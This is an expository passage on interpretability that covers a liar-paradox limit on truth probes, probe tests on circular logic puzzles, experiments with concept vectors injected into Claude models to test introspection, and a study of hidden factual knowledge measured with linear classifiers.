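However good probes become, none can be right about every sentence. The word "true" is itself a predicate, and the sentences in its extension are the true ones. A perfect probe would pick out exactly those sentences. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, shows that this is impossible by using a relative of the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Call the following sentence D:

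The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE.

The argument runs:

1. Suppose a probe outputs TRUE for every true sentence and FALSE for every false one.
2. English can describe the probe and its outputs, so D is a sentence the probe must classify.
3. D is true if and only if the probe outputs FALSE for D.
4. By step 1, the probe outputs TRUE for D if and only if D is true.
5. So the probe outputs TRUE for D if and only if it outputs FALSE for D, which is impossible.
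6. So no such probe exists.

Jansma compares this with Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a truth predicate that covers all its own sentences. The same problem arises for any method of classifying sentences that English can describe, whether or not it uses a linear probe.

Graded scores help with the ordinary liar sentence. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, it should also have score 1 − x, and x = 1/2 satisfies both. But Jansma points out that "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0. A third label doesn't help either. If a probe outputs NEITHER for D, it hasn't output FALSE, so D is false and the probe should have output FALSE.

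To test this, Jansma built a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 sentences, it classified 94% of another 36 correctly. It also correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone doesn't make a sentence too hard for the probe. On sentences like D, its scores followed no clear pattern.

The argument limits what probes can do, but it doesn't show that sentences or internal states lack truth conditions. D is about the output of a particular piece of software, the probe. D is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. The contradiction appears only if we assume that the probe is never wrong.

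People face a similar limit. The sentence "Mia will never believe this sentence" is false if Mia ever believes it and true if she never does, so she must either believe a falsehood or miss a truth. Nobody would conclude from this that her beliefs can't be true or false. Similarly, a language model might represent D as false and be mistaken. A probe that reported that representation would still be right about what the model represents as true, so Jansma's argument doesn't rule out a probe that is always right about that.

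Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested models on statements that refer to each other in a circle but aren't paradoxical. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. No statement can be evaluated first, because each depends on another. But only one of the eight possible combinations of truth values is consistent, with A and B true and C false.

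Four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families often called these circular puzzles inconsistent, 31 percentage points more often than versions that broke the circle without changing the answer. Bae also fitted truth directions to simple arithmetic and used them as probes of the models' activations. The probes recovered the right answer with scores between 0.69 and 0.85 for the versions without a circle, but only between 0.44 and 0.51 for the circular ones, which is about what guessing would give. The circular statements do have truth values, so a probe's failure to find a value doesn't show that there isn't one. The probes also failed when Bae rewrote the puzzles as logical constraints that didn't mention truth, so circularity isn't the only thing that can make them fail.

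### Thinking about one thing while writing another

The statements in these experiments appeared in the text the models read, but Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for content that was absent from the sentence a model was writing. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. At different layers, Lindsey measured how closely the activations for the written words aligned with a vector for "aquariums".

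In some layers, the activations aligned with the aquarium vector, although the sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. The alignment was weaker when the model was told not to think about aquariums, but still above its usual level. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling it to do so. The basic result held for all the models studied, and newer ones showed some signs of distinguishing more clearly between thinking about a word and writing it.

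Here the model represents content that it doesn't assert and that doesn't appear in the sentence it writes. But "aquariums" is only a partial content, like the concept green, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate by itself. The experiment gives good evidence of unspoken content, but weaker evidence that such content can be true or false. Measuring alignment also doesn't show whether the aquarium vector affects anything later. The prompt contained the word, so the model may have carried it along without using it.

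Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence of downstream use. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When they asked about it in the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. If they also added a vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text it could read. The added content affected the answer even though the model had not expressed it in words at the point where it was added.

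### Putting a vector into words

In a further experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers might add a "thought" to their activations and asked whether they noticed one. He made one vector, for capital letters, by subtracting activations for ordinary text from activations for text in capitals. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had printed anything from which it could have worked out the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when a vector of the right strength was added at the right layer. When Lindsey added nothing, the company's public models reported no injected thought in 100 trials.

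*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be correct, it must depend on that state, and the state must influence it directly, without the model first reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and merely having an urge to say "loud" is not enough. The experiments provide evidence for the first three conditions but only indirect evidence for the fourth. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, also reports no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the part of an assistant, which suggests that it comes more from the later stages of training than from learning to predict text.

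In a successful report, the detection and the name of the concept depend on the vector, but other details may come from the model's habits of description. Opus 4.1, for example, called the injected thought "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented such details, perhaps because of the wording of the prompt.

The same problem arises when researchers use a second language model to describe a vector from the first. Suppose the vector comes from the words "The city of Riga is in", and the second model's description mentions Latvia. The first model may have represented Latvia, or the second may have detected only Riga and added the country from its own training. To find out, researchers can train the first model on a fact that the second was never given, such as the location of an invented city. If the second model can then name the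 location from the vector alone, the information must have come from the vector. Researchers can also swap in a vector from an unrelated text and ask the same question. If the description stays the same, it does not depend on the vector.

Passing these tests would show where a description came from, but not that the first model uses the content. The second model interprets the first from the outside, as a forester tells a tree's age from its rings.

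### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have factual knowledge that doesn't reach their answers. They define knowledge by whether some method of scoring answers puts the correct ones above the incorrect ones:

K = (number of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order) / (number of pairs).

For example, if a question has two acceptable spellings of the right name and three wrong names, there are six pairs. A method that orders five of them correctly has K = 5/6, or about 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses the model's internal states gives a clearly higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

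They asked Llama, Mistral and Gemma models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom, and collected about 1,000 answers to each question from the model. They trained a linear classifier on the activations for other questions and answers, then used it to score these answers. For comparison, they also scored each answer by the probability that the model would give it, and by the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether it was correct. On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher than that of the best of these other measures, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

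For more than half the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer themselves. In 9% of the questions, the classifier scored it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it once. Using the classifier to choose among answers that the models did produce raised accuracy by 12% compared with taking each model's most obvious answer.

These results count against the idea that a vector has content only if that content appears in the model's text at some point. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a different prompt might have drawn out the missing answers. The classifier also received each answer together with the question, so it measured something closer to recognition than to recall, as when someone who can't remember who wrote a novel picks the right name from a list.

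A missing answer also doesn't show that the information has no effect inside the model. The information might influence other answers, or help the model continue a text that already contains the right name. But the classifier outperformed the models' own judgements of whether an answer was correct, so at least some of the information it used didn't fully reach those judgements. And when the classifier picked the best answer, the consumer of the information was a tool that the researchers had added, like the computer that reads brain signals to move a robotic arm. To find out whether the model itself uses the information, researchers would have to intervene on the activations that the classifier reads.
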